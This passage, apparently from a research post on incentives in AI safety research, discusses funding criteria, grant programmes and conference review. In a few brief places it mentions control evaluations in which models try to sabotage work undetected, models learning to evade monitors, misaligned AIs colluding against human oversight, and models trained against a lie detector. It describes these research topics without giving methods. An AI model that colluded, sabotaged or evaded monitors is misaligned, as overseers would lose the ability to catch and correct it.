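Here A and B are the weights the researcher gives to structural and single-system work. (B no longer means the principal's benefit.) Each weight is the good the researcher thinks the work does plus any personal reward for doing it. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first month on a problem is worth more than the tenth. At the best split, moving an hour from one kind of work to the other gains nothing, so A/(2√e) = B/(2√(1 − e)), which rearranges to

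e/(1 − e) = (A/B)².

A researcher who thinks structural and single-system work do equal good might give each a value of 1. If grants, jobs and status add 0.2 to structural work and 1 to single-system work, their total values are A = 1.2 and B = 2. The ratio of time spent on structural work to time spent on single-system work is then (A/B)² = 0.36, so the researcher spends about 26% of their time on structural work.

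A colleague gets no such rewards but thinks structural work is only 0.6 times as productive, perhaps because nobody knows how to make progress on it. For the colleague, A = 0.6 and B = 1, which again gives 0.36 and about 26%, so the two researchers' diaries and publication lists look identical.

If the rewards disappeared, the first researcher would go to 50% and the colleague would stay at 26%. Many intermediate cases fit the same observation, and the table includes one.

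| What drives the choice | Judged value (structural, single-system) | Added reward (structural, single-system) | Time on structural work | Time after rewards end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1, 1 | 0.2, 1 | 26% | 50% |
| Judgement | 0.6, 1 | 0, 0 | 26% | 26% |
| Some of each | 0.8, 1 | 0.1, 0.5 | 26% | 39% |

The numbers are arbitrary, but the difficulty they illustrate is general. Even an accurate count of papers or staff can't show whether incentives or judgement explains a given split, because either could produce it.

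Large rewards don't necessarily distort how researchers divide their time. If grants and jobs added 1 to both kinds of work, the first researcher would have A = B = 2 and would still divide their time equally. The incentive explanation therefore needs evidence that the rewards are unequal and that researchers respond to the difference. Holmström and Milgrom's agent, who gets nothing from unmeasured work, corresponds to A = 0 and spends no time on it. Researchers who care about structural problems should respond less sharply than this agent.

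Economists have the same trouble with much simpler choices. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) discusses the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two motives (selfish and fair) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types would offer half, including two selfish types who would do so because they expected the other player to refuse anything less.

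Manski proposes measuring beliefs separately by asking people for probabilities. We could ask the two researchers how much good they expect another year of each kind of work to do. Honest answers would distinguish them, since one would say "about equal" and the other would rate structural work lower. Whether such answers would settle the wider dispute depends on where the beliefs came from.

### Behaviour, membership and belief

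Rewards can change what a person does, who stays in the field, and what a person comes to believe is important. Any of these effects can produce the same 26%, but they differ in how quickly the field would change if funders and employers changed the rewards.

In the worked example, the researcher's behaviour changes because the payoff changes, while their beliefs stay the same. There is good evidence that pay can have this effect in ordinary jobs. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) studied Safelite, a company that fits car windows, as it moved its workers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Average output rose by about 36%, and more than half of that gain came from the average worker producing more.

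Part of the remaining gain came from a change in who worked there. The most productive workers became less likely to leave, and Safelite found it easier to hire others like them. Slower workers lost nothing by staying because Safelite had guaranteed roughly the old wage, but faster workers had a new reason to stay. Lazear's study shows that both effects can be large when people do one easily monitored task. It provides much less evidence about whether people neglect work that nobody measures, and Lazear mentions better quality as a possible reason for some firms to keep hourly pay.

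Funding could shift AI safety toward single-system problems without any researcher changing topic, because it affects who stays in the field. Suppose a field starts with 1,000 people on structural problems and 1,000 on single-system ones, and nobody joins. Each year, 80% of the structural researchers and 90% of the others get the funding they need to stay. After nine years, 134 structural researchers and 387 single-system researchers remain. The structural share has fallen from 50% to 26%, even though all 521 might truthfully say that money never influenced their choice of problem.

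Selection partly explains this case, even though money causes it. Different rewards would not alter what the remaining researchers work on, but they would change who joins and stays in later years. Someone who looked for an effect one year after a new grant programme began could easily miss it.

Imitation can make such a shift harder to reverse. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model AI researchers who either write papers designed for acceptance or do exploratory work, and reviewers who either check papers carefully or rely on signals of quality that take little effort to assess. Members of each group copy whichever practice is better rewarded. Papers designed for acceptance take less effort to produce, so reviewers can end up with more papers and less time to check each one. They then rely more on the easy signals, which makes exploratory work less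 rewarding.

Under some conditions the model has two stable outcomes, one with mostly exploration and careful review, the other with mostly safe papers and superficial review. The same rules can lead to either, depending on where the community starts. So a small change in rewards might have little effect, while a large temporary change could have a lasting one. Liu and colleagues use illustrative numbers rather than estimates from real conferences, and exploration in their model isn't the same as structural work. Still, their result is a reason to doubt that a whole field would return to 50% as neatly as the researcher in the worked example does.

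Belief is the hardest of the three to observe. Holmström notes that employees learn what management wants from performance indicators, and that these indicators can have a surprisingly strong effect even when the bonuses attached to them are modest. But what employees think their boss wants can differ from what they themselves think is important. Still, a newcomer to AI safety who sees experienced funders paying for interpretability could reasonably take it as evidence that interpretability is useful. Someone who has spent five years on a topic also has personal reasons to think well of it.

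Suppose this happens to the first researcher in the worked example, who used to think both kinds of work were equally good but now thinks structural work is only 0.6 times as productive. With the rewards still in place, A = 0.8 and B = 2, and structural work falls to about 14% of their time. If the rewards then disappear, it rises to 26% and stays there, exactly like the colleague's. If asked to explain their choice, both would sincerely say that single-system work does more good. An observer could tell them apart only by knowing what each believed before the rewards began.

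## Grant criteria and the projects they favour

Funders publish their criteria, which makes grants the easiest of the four rewards to examine. Suppose two equally able teams each ask for £200,000. One wants to repeat the house-selling experiment on newer models, to see whether the training still makes their sales talk less misleading. The other wants to compare the British aristocracy, several oil states and Norway, to learn why some groups keep political influence and others lose it once the state no longer needs them. Both teams would finish on time and publish a paper, but their chances of being funded differ at several steps of a grant round.

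### Four calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the field's largest funders, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025).

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run two relevant grant programmes. Its Systemic Safety Grants opened in October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and fund research on how society can withstand the effects of AI. In *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the government promised £4 million for the first phase and £8.5 million in all. Each grant lasted 12 months, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from the Cambridge research centre C2D3. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with £15 million. New partners had raised that to £27 million by the time the institute announced the first grantees in *Funding 60 projects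 to advance AI alignment research*.

The newest funding call offers up to $10 million for research on AI agents that interact with each other, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Google DeepMind is funding it with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropy), the Cooperative AI Foundation, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Google.org, Google's charitable arm.

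| Call | Total | One grant | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants, 2024 | £4m at first, £8.5m planned | up to £200,000 | 12 months | Risks to infrastructure, the economy and public services |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | about $40m | $50,000–$5m | usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | 21 areas, nearly all about misaligned models |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £27m | £50,000–£1m | 6 months to 2 years | Stopping AI systems from taking dangerous actions |
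| Multi-agent call, 2026 | up to $10m | up to $1m | 1–2 years | Interacting agents that belong to different owners |

At $1.30 to the pound, the two calls about model behaviour were worth 3.5 to 5 times as much as the other two, depending on whether one counts the later phases of the Systemic Safety Grants.

Multi-agent research still received a larger share of the money in these calls than its small workforce would suggest. The 2026 call makes up about 12% of the money in the three technical calls, while only 2% of technical staff in the 2025 headcount worked on multi-agent and lock-in problems. This comparison is rough because four calls over nearly two years are only part of the field's funding, but it suggests that funders have recently given multi-agent problems more priority than researchers have.

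### Fitting the list of topics

A team first has to find a call that covers its subject. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas and promised to prioritise proposals within them, though it expected to fund some others. None of the 21 is about competition between developers, concentrated power or the loss of human influence. Two come close to multi-agent problems: tests of whether misaligned AIs could work together to get around human oversight, and research on hidden meanings in messages between models.

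The foundation marked eight areas as favourites, and the house-selling team could probably rewrite its proposal to suit one of them. The history team's best option was "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", one of three areas for which the foundation set a high bar. Another was new "moonshots" for aligning AI far more capable than people. The foundation encouraged applicants to avoid all three areas if they had a choice.

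The foundation also said that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to rank research by importance. It started from a concern about misaligned AI and chose areas that might reduce that danger. The list therefore partly reflects the funder's judgement about what matters, which makes it harder to separate incentives from judgement. A researcher may choose single-system work because of a grant, while the grantmaker offers the grant because they think single-system work does the most good.

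A topic list also makes some proposals easier to write. In a longer guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy (2025) explained what a "control evaluation" should contain. One team designs safeguards for getting useful work out of AI models, and another uses the models to try to sabotage the work without being caught. Open Philanthropy also specified the kind of task to use and suggested five projects. An applicant can start from this template, whereas the history team would have to invent its own method and persuade the evaluators to accept it.

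Under "alternatives to adversarial training" in the foundation's guide, proposals had to improve the worst-case behaviour of a single model, and monitoring the model from outside did not count. (Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them.) The foundation reasoned that monitors have flaws too, and that an attacker or the model itself might learn to evade them. Because it welcomed work on monitoring under a different heading, this apparent preference for single systems is weak evidence of its attitude to structural research.

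The history team could have applied for governance money instead. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* describes a separate call covering six areas, including international governance, law and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving ran another governance call, also titled *Request for Proposals*, with applications due in January 2026. So the foundation does fund structural work, but a machine-learning researcher moving into it must compete with policy specialists on criteria such as track record and strategic judgement.

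Grantmakers can also seek out projects that nobody has proposed. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement on the foundation's technical team in which trainees pitch neglected work to potential grantees and may write part of a future call for proposals.

The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* reduces the Alignment Project's scope to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The programme welcomes non-technical proposals, including work on governance and international relations, if they fit its priorities, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025).

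Some research on institutions did fit the grant criteria. The 60 winners announced by the AI Security Institute include a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information shape people's choices. They plan to model how an AI system adapts to its users and to design institutions around AI systems in use. Their question involves more than one model, but it is about how to align and control AI. The history team is asking how states treat people, and it would be hard to turn that into a question about aligning and controlling AI without changing the project.

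The Systemic Safety Grants were a much better match. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts them with "model safety" and calls their scope deliberately broad. Proposals could cover the economy, infrastructure, education, the media, law or health. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* adds infrastructure for AI agents and changes in the labour market to these topics. The history team's main obstacle would be the time horizon, because the institute wanted research on how AI could threaten society within two to five years.

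According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, 20 systemic projects received funding. In its answers to applicants, the institute encouraged those who were unsuccessful to try the Alignment Project. This advice was helpful because the new fund was much larger. It also gave people with a rejected structural proposal a reason to turn it into one about the behaviour of AI systems, which is the kind of shift that the incentive explanation predicts.

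### The first form

Most applicants to the Alignment Project never got beyond a short form. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget, plus a list of up to five earlier outputs. The first results were scheduled for about a week after the deadline. The institute received more than 800 proposals, shortlisted 101 (about one in eight), and funded 60 of those.

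The AI Security Institute assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. A feasible proposal needed clear objectives, a method and expected outcomes, and an actionable one needed tangible outputs and a plan for getting the results used. The house-selling team can name the models, the test set and the score it hopes to beat. The history team can promise a paper, which the institute accepts as a deliverable, but will find it harder to say who would act on the findings or what result to expect.

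Small disadvantages can compound, because the institute required applications to pass all five criteria. Suppose a typical proposal has a 60% chance of passing each criterion, and the five chances are independent. Its overall chance is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, which happens to be close to the real success rate of about 7.5%. Suppose a diffuse proposal does equally well on three criteria but has only a 40% chance each on feasibility and actionability. Its overall chance is 0.6³ × 0.4², or 3.5%, less than half the typical proposal's chance.

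Reviewers don't judge each criterion independently, and they may overlook a vague timeline if the idea is striking. The institute told applicants that it read the first forms as a whole, but that proposals clearly showing relevance, feasibility and practical impact were the most likely to be shortlisted.

Shortlisted teams then worked with a researcher from the institute to sharpen their plans, while rejected teams got no individual feedback. This order disadvantages diffuse proposals, because the teams that most needed help making a problem legible first had to make it legible enough on their own to be shortlisted.

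Reviewers in a medical school's grant competition gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, and also to proposals close to their own expertise. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016) reports this result from an experiment run during the competition. The researchers randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, and hid the applicants' names. They measured novelty by checking whether a proposal combined medical subject terms that earlier papers had not combined.

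The first result is a bad sign for a proposal that connects oil states with language models. The second suggests that a machine-learning reviewer might rate the history team's proposal higher than a historian would, since specialists may see more of its weaknesses. This weakens the simple claim that structural proposals fail because the wrong experts read them. However, all the proposals in the experiment were medical, and a reviewer who knows nothing about a subject's methods may react differently from one in a neighbouring specialty, for instance by doubting that those methods are research at all.

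Funders can also leave part of the decision to chance. The AI Safety Institute told applicants for the Systemic Safety Grants that it might use partial randomisation to decide which proposals reached its expert panel. If a funder rejects weak proposals and then draws lots among the rest, a plausible but unusual idea does not have to outscore a neat one to be selected.

### Milestones, short grants and renewal

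Winning teams still have to show progress. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, after a team has done the work and reported on its milestones. The AI Security Institute allows payment in advance only in exceptional cases. At the end of a project, it checks whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. If a team cannot finish, it may stop the funding or ask for part of it back, unless there are valid reasons.

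The house-selling team can plan to have its data ready by month two and its first trained model by month four. The history team can also set dates, such as when it will finish each country's case, but after reading about Norway it may conclude that it chose the wrong countries. That discovery could be the most valuable result of the first six months, yet under fixed milestones it would look like a delay.

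Under the 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences funds long projects through a series of one-year awards, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Later awards depend partly on progress towards the goals in the team's proposal. A team that wants a second year therefore has good reason to propose goals it is sure to reach.

Other grant terms were looser. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund the general operations of existing research organisations, as well as new academic labs, so some grantees would not have had to commit to a single project. The AI Safety Institute defined success for the first phase of the Systemic Safety Grants mainly as finding promising directions for larger grants and building a shared understanding of the field. The history team could meet that standard even if it changed its mind about Norway.

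Research in biomedicine provides evidence that grant terms affect what scientists do. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute funds people instead of specific projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The NIH grants were shorter and tied to defined projects.

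The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 prize winners, weighting the groups so that their earlier careers looked alike. The Howard Hughes investigators published 39% more papers than one would otherwise expect, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier work. One would expect more hits and more flops if patient funding leads people to take larger risks.

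The study can't isolate the effect of patience, because Howard Hughes investigators also got more money and prestige, and the institute didn't assign the awards at random. They were already outstanding scientists, so the same terms might do less for a newcomer. The study also measured bolder work within biology, so it gives a reason to expect that longer grants would help the history team carry out its project, but no reason to expect that they would lead the house-selling team to take up history.

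### The 2026 multi-agent call

The five funders of the 2026 call want research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different people and companies. They divide the subject into four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as simulated markets, in which researchers can study many agents at once;
- the science of how groups of agents behave, including how they fail and whether they develop abilities or goals that no single agent has;
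- the systems that agents use to identify themselves, build a reputation and make binding commitments;
- ways to detect and stop harmful behaviour in groups of agents, such as collusion.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* also has a long list of exclusions. The first is single-agent safety, including the alignment, interpretability and robustness of individual agents, so the house-selling team is ineligible. The funders also reject work that makes agents more cooperative but tests them only alone or in pairs, and solutions that need a single overseer for all agents.

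The funders also exclude purely conceptual, philosophical or policy-oriented work with no technical elements or plausible path to a technical application. The history team is therefore ineligible too. AI tools for helping people cooperate or for supporting democratic institutions are also excluded. So is technical work on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, which the funders describe as a related but distinct agenda. These exclusions rule out several of the structural problems that safety researchers worry about most.

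Douglas's proposed simulations of how ideas spread among agents would fit the grant criteria, but they would have to use advanced models in realistic conditions. The funders exclude simple game-theory experiments unless the team can credibly extend the results to such models.

The call moves money away from single-system problems without moving it towards diffuse ones, which fits the multitask model. If grants were the main reason researchers study one model at a time, calls like this one should change that fairly easily. They would do much less for problems such as gradual disempowerment.

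The funders want problems that commercial interests are unlikely to solve because of a failure in markets, coordination or incentives. They also want milestones and deliverables that are "ambitious yet well-defined" and feasible within one or two years, as the Cooperative AI Foundation explains. These criteria seem to be in tension, because a company might be expected to have already solved a problem that clear.

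Companies may neglect a shared test environment because it would benefit their competitors as much as themselves, even though any competent team could specify and build one. They may neglect other problems because nobody knows what a solution would look like. The grant criteria suit the first kind of problem far better than the second. The smaller tier of grants, up to $300,000, does allow exploratory research and pilot studies, and one listed topic is the theory of when a group of agents counts as an agent itself. Even for that topic, Schmidt Sciences asks for definitions that researchers can apply in realistic settings.

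The Cooperative AI Foundation doesn't fund lobbying or research whose outcomes focus on advocating specific policies or legislation. US law already restricts how charitable foundations can fund lobbying, so the funders had limited freedom in setting this rule. The ban probably matters less than it seems to, since a team could still study how a rule would affect a market of AI agents. The history team doesn't plan to campaign for anything, so its main barrier is the requirement for technical elements.

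Schmidt Sciences also offered larger and longer grants through its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, which invited technical research on risks from advanced AI. Projects could receive up to $5 million or more over one to three years, while a multi-agent team under the joint call can get at most $1 million over two years.

Google DeepMind expected the funders to name the winners in autumn 2026. The list will be better evidence of which projects the funders favour than the criteria are, because reviewers can apply "feasible" strictly or loosely. The call could also show whether researchers change topics when funders ask them to.

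### How far grants move researchers

Established scientists seem to be expensive to redirect. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much funding it takes to make scientists change direction, using data from the US National Institutes of Health, which invites some grant applications on set topics. Myers compared these topics with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied and how much money was on offer. Even a small change in direction required a substantial amount. Myers also found that targeted grants may be worth the extra cost, because the scientists who pursue them tend to be more productive.

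If AI safety researchers are similar, a call on a new topic will mostly attract people who already work near it. It would at first affect whose work continues, which is closer to the selection explanation. The same result suggests that a better-funded call for structural research would not quickly close the gap, even if money had helped create it.

Researchers may change topics more easily in AI safety than in biomedicine, since AI safety is young and many of its researchers have invested only a few years in a topic. Open Philanthropy reported that many researchers had switched into safety and produced impactful work. But switching from another part of machine learning to the safety of a model is a fairly small move, and for most of these researchers, switching to comparing oil states would be a much larger one.

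Some safety researchers complain more broadly that funding penalises ambition. They argue that ambitious proposals rarely have convincing short-term milestones and often come from people without a conventional record. Only a few dozen people may be able to judge such a proposal, and those people have their own favourite projects. Some also say that funders prefer technical work because its success is easier to assess.

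The written criteria partly support researchers who say that ambitious proposals face worse odds. Open Philanthropy sets a high bar for conceptual work and moonshots, which is close to an open admission that such proposals are less likely to be funded. But a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could quickly recall about $40 million in grants over one year for ambitious mathematical approaches to making AI safe, as much as the whole 2025 call was expected to spend. The grantmaker did not think this settled the question, and wanted to spend more on such work. Other researchers accept that ambitious proposals face a higher bar but think this is reasonable, because ambitious research is harder to do well.

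A project's ambition is also separate from whether it studies one system or many. People who complain that funders penalise ambition cite work such as attempts to fully reverse-engineer neural networks, theories of how deep learning works, and mathematical theories of goal-directed agents. Most of this work studies single systems. If funders do penalise ambition, that would help explain why researchers prefer modest projects to bold ones, but it would explain much less of their preference for studying one model over many.

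### Why funders want legible proposals

Funders have good reasons for their criteria, the first of which is accountability. The Alignment Project spends public money alongside donations from companies and foundations, and officials need to be able to show what the public money paid for. Milestones help them do this and let them stop a failing project early. But the institute behind the Alignment Project also ran the Systemic Safety Grants with much looser measures of success, so public accountability doesn't require it to define every outcome in advance.

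A better argument for written criteria is that they are fairer to unknown applicants. Without them, grantmakers would probably rely more on people they know and on those people's recommendations. The Alignment Project's first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and the AI Security Institute had no preference for large teams over independent researchers. A process like this helps a political scientist who knows no one in AI safety. But the institute also warns that approval is less likely without evidence of successful work in the field, which a researcher new to AI may not have.

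Criteria also help funders avoid paying for empty work. Without a clear question or stopping point, a project on the future of humanity could go on for years while the researchers rename the problem. Technical projects can be empty too, and Schmidt Sciences tries to prevent this by excluding work that mainly makes agents more capable and adds the safety analysis afterwards. Milestones are much better for identifying unfinished work than useless work. For example, the house-selling team could meet all of its deadlines and learn nothing about how a model would behave outside the test.

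These arguments justify asking for a clear question, a suitable method and a way to recognise failure. The history team could provide all three without an index of human influence. It could commit in advance to dropping its main hypothesis if states with strong courts and parliaments kept broad political rights after they stopped depending on their citizens' taxes. A two-year limit or a requirement for technical elements is harder to defend with the same arguments. Funders may have other reasons for those, such as rapid progress in AI or a lack of staff who can judge historical research.

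## Academic careers and publication venues

A grant lasts a year or two, but the resulting papers stay on a researcher's CV for decades. In machine learning, the papers that matter most for a career usually appear at conferences rather than in journals, above all at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Doctoral students often build a thesis from a few such papers, and university departments consider them when hiring and when deciding on tenure, a permanent post. Departments differ in how many papers they expect and how much they care about the venue, but a student who wants an academic job still has a strong reason to pick a project that conference reviewers will accept.

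### How a conference judges a paper

Reviewers for the main track of ICML 2026 had four weeks to read their assigned papers. ICML asked them to score each paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and to give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. Authors then replied, and area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, discussed the reviews with the reviewers. The conference accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, or about 27%, according to ICML (2026).

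ICML's criteria allow a reviewer to give full marks for significance to a paper about a market of AI agents, so they don't favour single-system problems as such. The pressure toward those problems comes from the evidence ICML expects. Its examples of good support are theoretical analysis and experimental results, and its reasons for rejecting a paper include weak evaluation and inadequate reproducibility. It also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a modest result can count as sound, while a potentially important idea has to meet the same technical standard. This is a sensible way to keep errors out, but it makes a small, well-tested claim safer to submit than a large one.

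Influential papers emphasise similar values. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) is a close reading of 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS. The most common justifications were performance, generalisation (how well a method works on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harms. All 100 papers predate the recent growth of safety research, and citations show what later researchers found useful, which may differ from what reviewers demanded.

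In 2026, NeurIPS tried to make room for other kinds of evidence by letting authors choose among five types of contribution and telling reviewers to apply the criteria differently to each. A theory paper needs no experiments. A "concept and feasibility" paper may present an idea too big to validate in one paper, though its claims still need rigorous support and the bar for novelty and significance is high. The history team could submit a theory paper if it turned its argument into a formal model, for instance one in which a ruler depends less on citizens' taxes each year and decides how much say to give them. Reviewers could then check the proofs, but the proofs wouldn't show whether real rulers behave like the one in the model.

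### What reviewers can check

A reviewer of the house-selling experiment can check whether the team kept test conversations out of the training data, whether it compared the trained model with a fair alternative, and whether human ratings support the measure of deception. If the reviewer doubts that the result holds for other models, the team may be able to test one more during the two-week reviewer discussion.

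A reviewer of the history team's paper can check its sources, its reasoning and its treatment of counterexamples. Judging whether the team chose countries that suited its argument is much harder, because the reviewer has to know about the countries it left out. Nobody can test what oil would have done to Norway without democracy, and the team can't add a serious study of another country in two weeks. A reviewer who accepts every claim about oil states may still doubt that those claims apply to states that depend on AI.

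The difference is smaller than it looks, because reviewers rarely rerun experiments. ICML's reviewer confidence scale includes options for reviewers who did not carefully check the mathematics or other details.

In AI security research, too, one kind of claim is easier to establish than another. A researcher can show that an attack works by breaking one system once, but showing that a defence works requires testing it against many attacks, and someone may still break it later. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that this is one reason the field produces more attacks than defences. Claims about how institutions behave are closer to claims that a defence works, since a single good counterexample can seriously weaken them.

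Zhang classified papers cited in 16 surveys and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Most of the imbalance came from security and computer vision conferences. At NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers. These counts only cover papers that surveys cite, so they don't measure a submission's chance of acceptance. They do suggest that machine-learning conferences publish plenty of work whose main claim is hard to prove, provided there is some way to test it, such as scoring a defence against known attacks.

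Papers about institutions can also succeed in the main track. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* examines how much a government gains by predicting who most needs help, compared with other measures such as expanding its bureaucracy. It uses mathematical models and data on long-term unemployment in Germany. It was one of ICML's six outstanding papers in 2025, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025). So the history team's difficulty at such a conference probably comes more from its method than its subject.

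### Position papers

ICML and NeurIPS also have tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about what people should do. The conference version of the gradual disempowerment paper, *Position*, appeared in the 2025 proceedings through ICML's track. ICML asks for positions that are non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives, and requires a section on opposing views. Reviewers score the support for the position, its significance, its potential for discussion, the clarity of the argument and the use of related work. ICML tells them not to comment on whether they agree with the position.

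An argument about institutions can meet all of these criteria, but the history team might still struggle to publish one. ICML wants position papers to end with plausible steps and make clear who should take them. NeurIPS welcomes methods from any discipline, but it excludes literature reviews and limits papers to nine pages, which leaves little room to compare the British aristocracy, several oil states and Norway. A careful comparison that ends without a recommendation fits neither the main track nor the position track. The team could add a recommendation, such as strengthening courts before governments automate their civil services, but it would then have to defend advice that its evidence only partly supports.

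Position papers on social questions have won prizes at ICML. One of the two outstanding position papers in 2025 argued that AI safety should prioritise the future of work, including AI's effect on inequality. The 2026 prize went to a paper arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*). In the 2026 main track, *The Obfuscation Atlas* received an honourable mention for studying what happens when a language model is trained against a lie detector, and the committee praised its combination of experiments and proofs. A few prizes are weak evidence about ordinary submissions, but these fit a division of labour with experiments on models in the main track and arguments about society in the position track.

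In 2025, its first year, the NeurIPS position track was much harder to get into than the main track. The organisers accepted 40 of the 496 papers they fully considered, or about 8%, according to NeurIPS (2025). The main track accepted 24.5% of 21,575 submissions, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (2025), a forum post by the user root. The organisers chose the low rate to give each accepted paper more attention, so it doesn't show that they disliked structural arguments. If anything, many people complained of a bias against technical topics, according to NeurIPS (2026). About 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive, and decisions came so late that some authors missed deadlines to submit elsewhere. Such a delay can matter as much as a rejection to a student near the end of a doctorate.

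For 2026, the organisers planned to bring acceptance rates closer to those of the other tracks. They received 969 submissions and, at the main track's 2025 rate, would accept about 240. NeurIPS (2026) also reports that detection software found signs of AI-generated text throughout 273 submissions. If AI has made arguments easy to produce, reviewers have another reason to prefer evidence they can check, though AI can now run many experiments too.

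It is less clear how much a position paper helps its author get a job. Position papers appear in the same proceedings as other papers, but ICML requires their titles to start with "Position:", so anyone reading a CV can tell them apart. A department that wants someone to run machine-learning experiments learns little from a position paper about whether the applicant can do so. A student could probably add one to a thesis full of experiments without much risk, but a thesis made up entirely of position papers would be riskier. The gradual disempowerment paper is weak evidence of how such a student would fare, because one of its authors, David Krueger, is already a professor.

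### Safety and ethics as separate communities

Other conferences are more open to the social sciences. The best known are AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency. Dobbe's paper on system safety, for example, appeared at FAccT. Reviewers at these conferences are more likely than a typical ICML reviewer to know how to judge interviews or a case study.

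Safety researchers seldom write papers with people who publish on AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, including AIES and FAccT, by keyword. They found that 2,874 papers used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms, and 609 used both. Among authors with more than one paper, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same category, significantly more than when the researchers shuffled the labels at random. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

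These figures make the split look more complete than it is, since about half of the authors in the network had used both safety and ethics terms. Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship because they consider citations a noisier sign of engagement. A safety researcher may read and cite work on ethics without writing a paper with its authors.

Some ethics papers also study single-system problems, such as a test for racial bias in one model, even if they appear at FAccT. But the split probably makes structural work harder, because it separates many of the people who study institutions from many of those who worry about catastrophe. Some ethicists complain that existential risk distracts from present harms, while some engineers complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The history team could face both complaints, since it studies a speculative danger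 and has no model to improve.

The career value of these conferences probably depends on the department. A paper at FAccT may impress a school of information or law more than a machine-learning group that hires mainly based on NeurIPS papers. The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) tries to bring the safety and ethics communities together. One participant interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* felt that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought its attempts to bridge the two communities had not quite worked in 2026.

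### What researchers report as barriers

For that study, Jessica Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, recruited mainly through IASEAI, and interviewed 17 of them. Of the 93, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI in its social setting, 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory. About 71% were in academia.

The subject was research with human participants, such as interviews, surveys, experiments and fieldwork, which overlaps only partly with research on structural problems. A study of how officials come to depend on AI advice would belong to both. The history team's work is structural but relies on archives, not participants. A test of whether people can spot a lying chatbot needs participants but is about a single system.

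In every discipline, researchers valued human research more than they practised it. Their preference for field studies over laboratory studies was only about which kind they would do. The gap between value and practice is easy to overstate because the two were rated on different scales, practice from "never" to "always" and value from "definitely not" to "definitely". It also takes no effort to say in a survey that a method would be useful.

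The researchers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how severely various barriers had affected their ability to do human research. The study reports these ratings on a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

| Barrier | All | Technical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
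| Uncertainty about how to do it | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Preference to leave it to other disciplines | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Poor fit with the research goal | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Doubts that it is robust or useful | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Worries about publication | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.3 |
| Ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| Worries about career | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.0 |

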